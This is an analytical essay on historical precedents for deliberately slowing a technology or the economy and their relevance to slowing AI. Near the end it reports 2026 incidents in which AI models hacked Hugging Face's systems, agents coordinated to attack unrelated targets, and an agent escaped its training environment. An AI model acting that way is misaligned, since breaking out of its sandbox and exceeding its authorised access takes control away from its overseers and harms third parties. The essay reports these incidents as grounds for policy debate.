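Jeffrey Heninger, who investigated the three AI Impacts cases, argues in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that regulation can stop one industry while the rest of the economy carries on. In his view, a long halt to AI would not need a world police state or end in economic collapse. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and when regulation destroys such a cluster, it usually does not reappear in another country. Even the countries that still build nuclear reactors mostly use designs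 from before 1970.

Heninger adds that preventing an invention is much easier than stopping other countries from copying it. This favours acting early, but AI is already past that stage. A reader of *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* objected that many governments already want to lead in AI and have put it at the centre of their national strategies. The United States and China also each have a large cluster, so stopping one would leave at least one other.

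### Cases from biology and chemistry

Scientists started the best-known pause in research. In July 1974 a group of leading American biologists asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA that combines genes from different organisms), because the experiments might create dangerous microbes. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The American government issued official guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, as the work proved safer than feared. The pause lasted about seven months, and no industry yet depended on the work.

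Human cloning has stayed off limits for much longer. After the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep became public in 1997, many people expected a cloned baby within a few years. Karpf's *The myth of technological inevitability* revisits predictions in the magazine WIRED. The physicist Richard Seed wrote there, "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will," and a February 2001 cover announced that someone would clone a human in the next 12 months. Nobody is known to have done so. Dozens of countries ban human cloning, although no binding world treaty does. Cloned animals often have serious defects, and people who cannot conceive have other options.

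Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants would inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Nobody has announced another such birth since his experiment, but in 2025 at least two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, set out to develop embryo editing. Both said they would establish safety first. Preventive had raised about $30 million.

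The most successful restraint on an established industry is probably the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments first agreed to halve production and later to almost end it. Every country in the United Nations joined. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, which made staying out expensive, and rich countries paid poorer ones to switch. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government intervened.

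The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors and had no comparable way to catch cheats. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but little proof until a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia's president admitted the truth only in 1992.

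Scientists are now trying to stop a technology before it exists. Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or right hand. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms, and immune systems might fail to recognise it. In December 2024, 38 scientists called on researchers not to create one and on funders not to pay for it. Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror cells. The group expected that making a mirror bacterium would take at least another decade. Researchers would lose little by giving it up, since chemists can make useful mirror-image molecules without a living cell.

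### What separates success from failure

The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Case | Cheap substitute | Few producers | Cheating easy to see | Vivid harm | Military value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause | Other experiments | Yes | Partly | No | Unclear | No known breach |
| Human cloning | Fertility treatment | Yes | Partly | Yes | Low | No known cloned baby |
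| Heritable gene editing | Embryo screening | Yes, but rising | Partly | Yes | Low | One known breach |
| CFCs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low | Production almost ended |
| Biological weapons | Other weapons | No | No | Yes | Disputed | One enormous breach |
| Mirror bacteria | Ordinary chemistry | Yes | Partly | No | Low | Too early to tell |

Six cases are too few to separate the effects of five factors, especially since the factors that favour restraint tend to occur together. The clearest pattern is that people gave up little when they stopped a technology. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, supported international limits once it thought it could sell replacements. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that restraint works only in such conditions. In their view, countries could do without nuclear power because coal and gas did the same job,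 but they had no substitute for nuclear weapons.

Having few producers makes a technology easier to stop only if they cooperate. A few chemical companies could end most CFC production because their governments could regulate them, but the Soviet government ran its own weapons programme and protected it. How visible violations are also makes a big difference. Scientists found the illegal CFCs within a few years, whereas the Soviet programme survived for almost two decades after the treaty.

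Vivid harm seems less necessary for stopping a technology. The biologists of 1974 and 2024 acted before anyone had seen the harm they feared. But they were few, understood the argument and had little money at stake. Public opposition more often relies on remembered disasters. AI Impacts notes that opponents of challenge trials still cite the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

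Nuclear weapons are the hardest test of restraint because their military value is high. Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries started or considered, most of which they abandoned. Some of those countries had nuclear-armed allies to protect them. Heninger estimates that about ten countries now have the weapons, far fewer than could build them. So restraint has limited the number of nuclear powers without eliminating the weapons. A similar arrangement for AI would not prevent explosive growth, because the countries allowed to keep advanced AI would be the ones with the largest economies.

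### States that closed themselves off

Japan's Tokugawa government, which ruled from 1603 to 1868, controlled the making and ownership of guns, but its armies kept them and farmers used them against wild animals. The story that Japan gave up guns is the most dramatic account of a country abandoning a useful technology, and it is mostly wrong. Guns had become decisive in Japanese warfare by 1575. According to Kirkus Reviews (1979), Noel Perrin held in his 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun* that the Japanese turned away from them after 1637 for more than 200 years. Enomoto reports that Japanese historians have heavily criticised and flatly dismissed this claim.

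Japanese gun design did stagnate. The simplest explanation is peace, since the Tokugawa had ended a long series of civil wars and kept most foreigners out. A ruler with no serious enemies has little reason to pay for better weapons. Perrin also took the case as proof that an economy without growth can be prosperous and civilised. In his review, *A Giant Step Back*, the historian Richard Watt (1979) did not see how it could prove that. He had a good point, because a country can restrict guns while the rest of its economy, such as rice farming, keeps growing.

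Japan's isolation ended because an American naval squadron under Commodore Perry, including steam warships, arrived in 1853 to demand access to Japanese ports. Japan soon began buying modern weapons, and the Tokugawa government fell in 1868.

China's Ming dynasty stopped its great ocean voyages in the 1430s, and Portuguese ships reached the Indian Ocean at the end of that century. Heninger thinks the Chinese decision delayed colonialism worldwide by about 50 years. In both countries, the rulers could hold back for generations because their most dangerous future rivals were far away and growing slowly. A country whose rival was growing at 30% a year would have much less time.

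### Has anyone ever held back a general-purpose technology?

A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy, such as steam power, electricity or computing. All three met resistance, but nobody held any of them back worldwide.

In the 1810s, during Britain's industrial revolution, skilled textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines because they feared for their livelihoods. According to Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail*, the government deployed about 12,000 soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. There were never more than a few thousand active Luddites, in a country with up to a million textile workers. Britain tried to keep industrial machinery for itself by banning exports, but smugglers took the designs abroad.

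One British restriction on steam lasted three decades. An 1865 law limited steam-powered road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required a person to walk ahead carrying a red flag. Parliament relaxed these rules in 1896, when German and French companies were already selling cars. The law may have set back British road transport by decades, but steam trains, ships and factories kept spreading.

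Opponents of electricity mostly objected to how companies supplied it. After overhead wires had killed several people in New York, the city cut down many of the wires in 1889, and companies moved cables underground. Big Think describes angry movements of farmers and city workers who wanted fairer prices and less corruption from the industrialists who controlled railways and electricity. Governments eventually regulated prices and broke up some large companies, but people kept connecting their homes to the grid.

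Computing spread in much the same way. During the Cold War, Western governments restricted sales of computers to the Soviet bloc, and the Soviet leadership cancelled OGAS, a planned national computer network. These decisions may have held back the Soviet economy, but they did not slow computing in the United States or Japan. In the 1990s the American government tried to limit strong encryption, but Barnett and colleagues note that the effort collapsed within five years as the software spread online.

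This record is weaker evidence than it looks. The economist Richard Lipsey and two colleagues counted 24 general-purpose technologies in history. Even if people had tried to stop all 24 and failed every time, an attempt's chance of success could still be as high as about 12%, at the 95% confidence level. And nobody seriously tried to stop electricity or computing worldwide, so there are hardly any failures to count.

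The definition also excludes technologies that people succeeded in stopping early, because a technology counts as general-purpose only once it has spread through much of the economy. In the 1950s enthusiasts expected nuclear energy to power ships, aircraft and perhaps cars. It might have become a general-purpose technology if people had feared it less, though cost and weight would have ruled out many of those uses anyway.

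### How AI compares

AI has few good substitutes. A hospital might get much of what it wants from a specialised diagnostic system, but no other known technology would allow the whole economy to grow by 30% a year. Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, thinks people can create a substitute. His model, in *Technocalvinism*, is renewable energy, which governments subsidised until it could compete with coal. The equivalent would be AI that makes workers more productive without replacing them, which could raise incomes and keep people in work. But it would not produce explosive growth, because the supply of workers would still limit the economy.

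For now, AI depends on few producers, which makes it easier to slow. Heninger points out that at several stages of the chip supply chain, only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work. This advantage will shrink as training becomes cheaper. AI is also software, so a thief who copies a finished system can use it almost immediately, while someone who steals the plans for a reactor still has to build it.

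Violations of an AI ban would be only partly visible. Satellites can detect a large data centre, but AI Impacts notes that it may be hard to tell whether the centre is training a new AI or updating a search engine. An AI ban may also need to be much closer to complete than a ban on nuclear power. Two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one, so a ban that stops most plants removes most of the danger. But if a single AI system could threaten the whole world, stopping most projects might not be enough. Preventing explosive growth would not require such a complete ban, since one secret project could not transform world output quickly or unnoticed.

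AI has not yet caused a disaster as vivid as Chernobyl. In the comments on *We can prevent progress*, Grace's reply to people who think slowing technology is impossible, a reader argued that no earlier success had combined three difficulties: the danger has little political weight and no scientific consensus behind it, stopping would have massive economic costs, and countries would have to coordinate quickly. Another reader replied that awareness was rising fast, and that losing future gains is easier to accept than losing something people already have. Nobody was proposing to take away existing chatbots. By the same reasoning, people who have never experienced 30% growth would not feel its absence as a loss, though they might once a neighbouring country had it.

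Of the factors compared, military value is the least favourable to slowing AI. AI can help with hacking, intelligence gathering and weapons design, and faster growth pays for larger armed forces. Maas lists other features that made earlier technologies easier to abandon: a long and uncertain path to the final product, nothing profitable to sell along the way, and a single institution in charge. A government could cancel a nuclear-powered aircraft by closing one programme. AI companies, by contrast, sell products at every stage of development, which helps pay for the next.

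### Why there is no reliable base rate

The collections don't show what fraction of tempting technologies people have turned down, because none of them counts the technologies that people could have turned down but did not. The rate would be 28% if AI Impacts' 14 cases came from 50 equally tempting technologies, but 1.4% if they came from 1,000.

Nobody knows how many cases are missing either. A weapon that a committee rejected may be recorded only in an archive, so it is easier to overlook than one that exists. Maas suspects that this makes people underestimate how common restraint is. Edward Teller, for example, wanted to design a bomb with 670,000 times the power of the one dropped on Hiroshima, but few people have heard of it because nobody built it. Historians may also assume that any abandoned technology could never have worked.

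The opposite mistake is to count the failure of a bad product as restraint. Maas includes electric cars, which were popular in the United States around 1900, and attributes their decline to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine and adventurous. But petrol cars could also travel further and refuel in minutes, which would explain most of the decline. Nuclear-powered aircraft are a doubtful example too, because they were heavy and expensive as well as dangerous. The American supersonic airliner is another doubtful example.

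Progress often stops for years without any ban. In AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), Heninger found 18 plateaus, lasting 21 years on average, in 11 data series on things like locomotive power and bridge length. Wars, falling fuel prices, physical limits and regulation can all cause plateaus, so a 20-year plateau is poor evidence that anyone decided to stop a technology.

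The length of a restraint is equally hard to determine. Perrin says Japan gave up guns for more than 200 years, Maas describes a ban of 250 years, and Kelly says it lasted one century. If the historians are right, Japan may never have given up guns.

Another problem with Kelly's main finding, that bans have become shorter over time, is that his chart leaves out every ban still in force. A ban from 1700 could appear on it after lasting 200 years, but one from 1990 could appear only if it had failed within a few decades. Recent bans would therefore look short even if most were going to last for centuries. The chart also omits the continuing bans on human cloning, which are among the best recent examples of successful bans.

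Kelly takes the small number of bans as a sign that technology is hard to refuse, but it could equally mean that people seldom wanted to refuse it. Most inventions, like zips and ballpoint pens, frighten nobody. A fair test would include only technologies that many people feared and that promised large gains to their users. There may be a few dozen of these, and researchers would disagree about which to include.

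### Do backlashes usually fail?

Transformer gives reasons to expect the backlash against AI to fail. In the 1470s a Venetian monk who copied books by hand asked the city's ruler to act against the printing press, without success. New machines threatened some scribes and weavers, but many more people wanted cheap books and clothes. Similarly, AI may ruin the prospects of young lawyers while giving everyone else cheaper legal advice. Few groups of workers have permanently blocked a technology.

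Transformer also suggests that AI may be different because it threatens lawyers, doctors, writers and officials, who have a great deal of influence over governments and the media, whereas the Luddites had little political power. A reader added that displaced workers used to find jobs in new industries, but AI might take those jobs as well. If so, the losers could eventually outnumber the winners. Yet these professions might settle for licensing rules that protect their own jobs, which would leave AI research untouched.

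Barnett and colleagues make the stronger claim that people cannot refuse any technology that gives its users a quick and overwhelming advantage. They accept that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but say that it would take decades or centuries to benefit a country. Drago replies that their claim cannot be disproved, because they can always say that an undeveloped technology was not important enough. He notes that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never built carts, although they had good roads. This counterexample is weak, since the Spanish arrived with ships, horses and steel and conquered Mesoamerica.

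Both sides have a commercial interest in the answer. Barnett and his co-authors run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, and Drago's company wants to build AI that supports workers. Drago also asks why Mechanize needs to recruit engineers if full automation will happen anyway. Mechanize may want it to happen sooner, in which case it accepts that people can affect the timing.

Most of the disagreement is about how long a restraint can last. Kelly says that bans postpone a technology, and Barnett and colleagues accept that delays are possible. Grace replies in *We can prevent progress* that slowing AI a lot would generally be enough. Heninger's examples of worldwide pauses mostly lasted about 50 years. If AI capable of replacing human workers became feasible in 2032, a 50-year pause would postpone it until 2082, just after the last date that Davidson thought would leave time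 for explosive growth this century.

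## Economy-wide sacrifices: lockdowns, climate policy and birth limits

A country can give up nuclear power or modified crops and still grow by doing other things, which a cap on growth would prevent. The closest precedents are therefore the lockdowns of 2020, three decades of climate policy and China's limits on births, in which whole societies accepted less output, or fewer people, than they could have had. None of these societies was turning down 30% growth. But apart from safety, environmental damage is the most likely reason for people to turn down such growth, and the damage would come quickly at that speed.

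### How soon fast growth would heat the planet

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. World energy supply first passed 600 exajoules in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (2026). That averages about 19 trillion watts. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) spread a similar figure over the Earth's whole surface and got roughly 0.04 watts per square metre. The greenhouse gases people have emitted trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much, so waste heat hardly matters to the climate today.

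If energy use rose a hundredfold, it would release about 4 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has about the same effect, and climate scientists expect that to warm the world by around 3°C in the long run. When energy use grows at a yearly rate g, a hundredfold rise takes

years = ln(100) / ln(1 + g)

This comes to 18 years at 30% growth and 156 years at 3%.

Energy use can grow more slowly than output. Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy* reports that energy use has risen sixfold since the early 1950s while the world economy has grown fourteenfold, so its average annual growth rate was about two thirds of the economy's. The table gives the number of years until waste heat warms the planet about as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide.

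| Growth of energy use | Output grows 30% a year | Output grows 10% a year | Output grows 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As fast as output | 18 | 48 | 156 |
| Two thirds as fast | 25 | 71 | 233 |
| Half as fast | 33 | 94 | 309 |

Halving the growth of energy use therefore buys 153 years at today's pace but only 15 years under explosive growth.

The warming would soon get worse. Balbi and Lingam estimate it with a simple formula:

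warming = T × [(1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1]

T is the Earth's average temperature (288 degrees above absolute zero), Q is the waste heat per square metre, S is the strength of sunlight (1,360 watts per square metre) and A is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects (0.3). With Q at 4, the warming is only 1.2°C, because the formula leaves out knock-on effects such as extra water vapour in the air. With Q at 20, the warming is about 6°C, which Balbi and Lingam say might be enough for a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. Energy use growing at 30% a year would raise Q to 20 in 24 years.

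Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculate in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* that energy use growing at 15% a year would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. This is a fair illustration of explosive growth but a poor forecast, because it applies the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use to all the world's energy from the start. AI used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and on their own projection it would not match all other uses until about 2050.

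Carbon dioxide would cause trouble much earlier if fast growth ran on fossil fuels. Fossil fuels now emit about 38 billion tonnes a year. If that amount grew by 30% a year, the next 11 years would add as much carbon dioxide as people have emitted since 1850. Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, used American data on what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could expand with existing technology, and found that it could double in about a year. But building the machinery for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. An economy run entirely on clean electricity would grow more slowly, though still very fast by today's standards, so insisting on clean power would be a mild form of deliberate slowdown.

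### Cleaner technology and industry in space

Solar power also adds less waste heat, since much of the sunlight that a panel absorbs would have warmed the ground anyway. Balbi and Lingam calculate that, in the ideal case, it adds about 30% as much heat as the same amount of nuclear or fossil power. At 30% annual growth, that would delay reaching a given level of waste heat by less than five years. Real panels turn about a fifth of the sunlight they receive into electricity, so supplying a hundred times today's energy would also mean covering roughly a third of the world's land.

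Nachtrieb and Smith think the obvious next step is to collect solar energy in space. Smith works at Blue Origin, a rocket company that would benefit. Factories and data centres would have to move to space along with the power stations, because energy sent down from orbit still heats the Earth. Computing is the easiest part to move, since its results weigh nothing, and SpaceX has applied for permission to launch AI data centres. Heavy industry in orbit is much further off, and it would have to arrive within two or three decades to help.

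Even without these remedies, waste heat, like satiation, is a better reason to end explosive growth than to prevent it. After 18 years of 30% annual growth, average income would exceed $2 million if the population stayed the same, and people that rich could easily afford to stop growing their economies. Countries might still disagree about which of them should stop, because each keeps most of the income from its own growth while the heat affects everyone.

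### The lockdowns of 2020

World output fell by about 3% in 2020, the largest drop since the Second World War. Forecasters had expected growth of about 3%, so the pandemic cost roughly 6% of a year's output. Most governments restricted work, travel or shopping within weeks of each other, without a treaty or inspectors. This appears to be the best evidence that the whole world can choose to produce less to be safe.

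But many people would have stayed at home without being told to. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, tried to separate the effect of stay-at-home orders in the United States from the effect of fear. They used mobile phone records to count visits to 2.25 million businesses between March and the middle of May. The spread of the virus both frightened customers and led officials to issue orders. A simple comparison of places with and without orders, which suggested that the orders cut visits by about half, is therefore misleading.

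Goolsbee and Syverson therefore compared similar businesses within the same commuting zone, an area where people live and work, but on opposite sides of a legal border. For example, Moline and Rock Island, in Illinois, had a stay-at-home order, while neighbouring Davenport and Bettendorf, in Iowa, never did. People on both sides read the same news and faced much the same danger, so any difference in visits to businesses should come from the order.

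Customer visits fell by 60 percentage points overall, and lockdown orders explained only 7 of those points. The result was almost the same whether the neighbouring areas used for comparison never had an order or had one later. Imposing an order reduced visits by about 8%, and lifting it raised them by about 5%. Customers also stayed away more where more local people had died, and they moved from busy shops to quiet ones, which is consistent with fear.

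The 7-point estimate may be too low. An order in Illinois could have alarmed people in Iowa too, and a comparison across the border would miss that effect. Visits are also an imperfect measure of output, since someone who shops half as often may buy twice as much each time. Goolsbee and Syverson cite a study by Gupta and colleagues, who attributed 60% of the fall in employment to state policies but could not rule out that the fall had begun before the policies.

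If the low figure is roughly right, the lockdowns are a weak precedent for slowing AI. In March 2020, people could make themselves safer by staying at home even if others did not, but nobody can escape a dangerous AI system by refusing to use it. An AI slowdown would therefore depend on rules, and in this study lockdown rules account for little more than a tenth of the sacrifice. Governments also softened the loss with about $17 trillion in spending, tax relief, loans and guarantees by late 2021, according to the International Monetary Fund.

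China kept its COVID rules the longest, with very strict controls for almost three years. Its economy grew by about 3% in 2022, against a government target of about 5.5%. The government dropped most of the controls that December, after street protests and while a more contagious variant was spreading despite the restrictions.

### What governments have given up for the climate

Climate policy is closer to an AI slowdown in one respect, since people pay now to avoid a danger that will mostly come later and fall partly on others. The estimated cost is low. In 2022 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported that keeping warming to about 2°C would leave world output in 2050 between 1.3% and 2.7% lower than under existing policies, before counting the damage avoided. That is less than a tenth of a percentage point of growth a year. The stricter limit of 1.5°C would lower output by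 up to 4.2%. By comparison, keeping growth at 3% a year if AI made 30% possible would mean giving up 27 percentage points of growth a year.

Governments have been reluctant to impose even the smaller cost. Carbon taxes and permit schemes cover just over a quarter of the world's emissions. They raised about $100 billion in 2024, or 0.1% of GWP, and most of that was transferred within the economy rather than lost. In 2018 the French government cancelled a fuel tax increase of a few cents a litre after weeks of "yellow vest" protests and riots. Canada ended its carbon charge on consumers in 2025, although most households had been getting more in rebates than they paid directly.

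Most governments have instead tried, with some success, to cut emissions without giving up growth. UNN's *Global CO₂ emissions from fossil fuels reached a record 38.1 billion tons* (2025) reports that 35 countries had cut their emissions while their economies grew, twice as many as a decade earlier. World emissions from fossil fuels still rose by 0.9% a year over the past decade. Output grew by about 3% a year, so emissions per unit of output fell by roughly 2% a year. If output grew by 30% a year, they would have to fall by 23% a year to keep total emissions constant.

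Clean energy is growing fast, but so far it has mostly met new demand. The International Energy Agency's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* reports that renewables and nuclear power covered nearly 60% of the growth in energy demand in 2025. Wind and solar supplied 18% more than the year before, according to Carbon Brief, but coal, oil and gas also reached record highs. If total demand grew 30% a year and wind and solar kept growing at their present pace, their share of it would shrink.

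Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions see rare decline* (2026) reports that fossil emissions will probably fall by 0.4% in 2026, which would be the first fall since the pandemic. Renewables contributed, but so did the war in Iran, which closed the Strait of Hormuz and made oil expensive. The climate scientist Corinne Le Quéré expects emissions to rebound when the oil crisis ends, as they did after the pandemic and the financial crisis. Only unwelcome shocks have cut energy use quickly, and people returned to their old habits afterwards.

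No national government appears to have made lower growth a goal. Bhutan measures "gross national happiness", and New Zealand introduced a "wellbeing budget" in 2019, but both governments kept trying to raise incomes. A few countries have accepted slightly slower growth, but only as a side effect of policies to clean the air or limit climate change.

### Limits on population

China's birth limits lasted much longer than any lockdown. In 1979 and 1980, the government announced a limit of one child for most families. Many rural couples could have a second if their first was a girl, and ethnic minorities had looser limits. The government raised the limit to two for everyone in 2016 and to three in 2021.

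Officials enforced the policy with fines, dismissals and force. In 1983, doctors performed about 14 million abortions and 21 million sterilisations, many of them coerced. Because many parents wanted a son, some aborted female fetuses or abandoned baby girls. By the mid-2000s China had about 120 newborn boys for every 100 girls, and it now has tens of millions more men than women.

Demographers disagree about how many births the policy prevented. The government's figure is 400 million. Martin Whyte, Wang Feng and Cai Yong called that a myth. They noted that the average number of children per woman had already dropped from nearly six in 1970 to under three in 1979, and that families in other developing Asian countries also became much smaller. The early drop was not entirely voluntary, because part of it came from an official campaign for later marriage and fewer children. Another demographer,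 Daniel Goodkind, defended a total close to the government's by counting the births prevented by all restrictions since 1970, plus the descendants those children would have had.

China's one-child policy shows that a determined state can, for more than 30 years, restrain something people want very much, but it is poor evidence that a state would restrain economic growth. China's leaders limited births because they wanted output per person to rise faster, and the economy grew at close to 10% a year while the policy was in force. They also had little to fear if other countries did not limit births, since a larger population in India or Indonesia did not threaten China.

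Births did not recover after China lifted its birth limits. They fell from about 18 million in 2016 to 9.5 million in 2024, even though officials encouraged people to have more children. City life, expensive housing and a smaller generation of young women explain much of the decline, and some families had got used to having one child.

Swiss voters voted on a gentler population limit in June 2026. The right-wing Swiss People's Party proposed to keep the number of residents, now about 9.1 million, below 10 million until 2050, mainly by restricting immigration. Donmez (2026) reports in *Nearly 55% Swiss voters reject 10M population cap initiative* that supporters complained of pressure on housing, transport and public services. The government replied that the economy needed foreign workers and that the cap could end free movement with the EU. The proposal lost, with 45% of the vote.

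The party had presented the cap as a measure for "sustainable population development", according to IamExpat's *SVP's "No 10 million Switzerland!" initiative fails in referendum vote* (2026). Much of the countryside voted for it, while 84% of voters in Bern and 76% in Zurich voted against. The cap won 45% of the vote, so a limit on expansion can come close to passing in a very rich country. But many of its supporters were probably thinking more about immigration than growth.

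### The case for degrowth

Supporters of degrowth want rich countries to make planned cuts to their energy and material use in a way that lowers inequality and improves people's lives. They expect GDP to fall as a result. Post-growth economists such as O'Neill and colleagues would let GDP rise or fall.

Besides making the environmental case, both groups argue that rich countries would lose little by producing less. People in Costa Rica live slightly longer than people in the United States, on about a fifth of the income. Typical proposals include a shorter working week, guaranteed jobs, better public services, higher taxes on wealth and limits on wasteful products such as private jets.

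Naudé (2023), in *Melancholy Hues*, argues that degrowth is an expensive way to cut emissions, amounts to austerity for the working class, and has no realistic chance of winning political support. He thinks it might even make the environment worse. But he also expects ordinary growth to exceed the planet's limits, and he recommends preparing for some kind of social collapse.

Shrinking the whole economy evenly would be an expensive way to cut emissions. The world produces roughly $3,000 of output for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits from fossil fuels, so cutting a tonne this way would cost about $3,000. Companies in the EU have recently paid less than €100 for a permit to emit a tonne. Supporters of degrowth would answer that they want to shrink the dirtiest and least useful industries first, which would cost much less per tonne, but people would have to agree on which industries those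 are.

Public support for limiting growth depends on the question. Stefan Drews and Jeroen van den Bergh surveyed about 1,000 people in Spain and found that most thought growth and environmental protection were compatible. About a third wanted the government either to ignore growth or to stop it, and very few wanted growth at any cost. People have been less willing to limit growth in a real vote. In February 2025, 70% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal by the Young Greens to bring the economy within the planet's natural limits in ten years.

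Explosive growth would change this debate, because the usual degrowth proposals start from an economy growing at 2% or 3%. Someone who thinks today's output is already too high would find 30% growth appalling, and many who reject degrowth might agree. Post-growth policies would also be harder for one country to maintain alone. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder compares two equally large countries that could both grow extremely fast. If one reinvests all its output and the other consumes half, the first produces about twice as much after two years. He argues that such competition makes restraint unstable.

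### Losing income and missing a gain

A carbon tax or a lockdown takes away something people already have, whereas a growth cap would take away only a future gain. In 1992 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated from experiments with gambles that a loss weighs about 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size. The failure of fuel taxes may therefore make a growth cap look harder to adopt than it would be.

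But a missed gain can feel worse than a loss if it is large enough. A 3% fall in income, like the fall in world output in 2020, costs a household earning $50,000 a total of $1,500, which feels as bad as missing a gain of about $3,400. If incomes could grow by 30% and a cap holds them to 3%, the same household gains $1,500 instead of $15,000, so it misses $13,500. The cap is then a much larger sacrifice than the 3% fall, provided the household compares its income with what it could have had.

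People also get used to growth. After a few years of 30% growth, families would have taken out mortgages they could repay only if their incomes kept rising, governments would have promised pensions on the same assumption, and savers would own shares priced for many more years of boom. A cap on growth would then cause real losses even though nobody's pay fell. A delay agreed before the boom would avoid most of these losses, but not all, because investors in AI companies have already paid for some of the growth they expect.

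Workers who expect AI to take their jobs would face the opposite trade-off. Fast growth would cost them their current salary, and they might get a share of the new wealth if the government decided to give them one. A slowdown would protect their existing income, just as the French protesters wanted to protect theirs when they blocked the roads in 2018.

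## What companies and governments have done to slow AI so far

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and asking governments to impose the pause if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who launched his own AI company, xAI, that July. No lab announced a pause, and no government ordered one.

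In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of the day could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a reasonable argument about safety research, but it is weaker for governments, which could have used the time to start writing laws.

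Anthropic had already held back the first version of Claude for about six months, partly to avoid starting a race, Amodei recalled at the Council on Foreign Relations. The race started anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so Anthropic lost business without slowing the industry.

### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Anthropic, Meta and Google then reported break-ins by their own models, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Also in July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and then improve faster than anyone could understand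 or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could slow this process later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). OpenAI stopped training again in September after an AI agent escaped from its training environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Late that month, it also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

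These pauses were short, and they came in a year when progress sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. On a scale where GPT-4o scores about 0.90, the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

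OpenAI would therefore have to pause for about six weeks out of every seven to return to its old average speed through pauses alone. A two-week pause looks very small by comparison. The newer rate comes from less than a year of data from one company, so it may not last.

### Amodei's plan and the replies

Amodei had signed the staff letter, and in September he went further, saying that companies should slow down now. His first reason was that AI had been helping to build its successors since roughly the summer, which made progress much faster. His second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together like a fanatical group, attacking targets unrelated to their task. He feared that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

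His plan has three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and its promises.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

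Training and research would continue under this plan. Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research before AI reached critical levels of capability.

Amodei's rivals agreed quickly. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, quotes Musk's reply, "Dario is right", and reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to admit outside evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Altman's promise committed OpenAI to little, because evaluators don't slow development themselves. They would matter once a company had agreed to a limit that needed checking. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that the labs have not given evaluators access to everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets.

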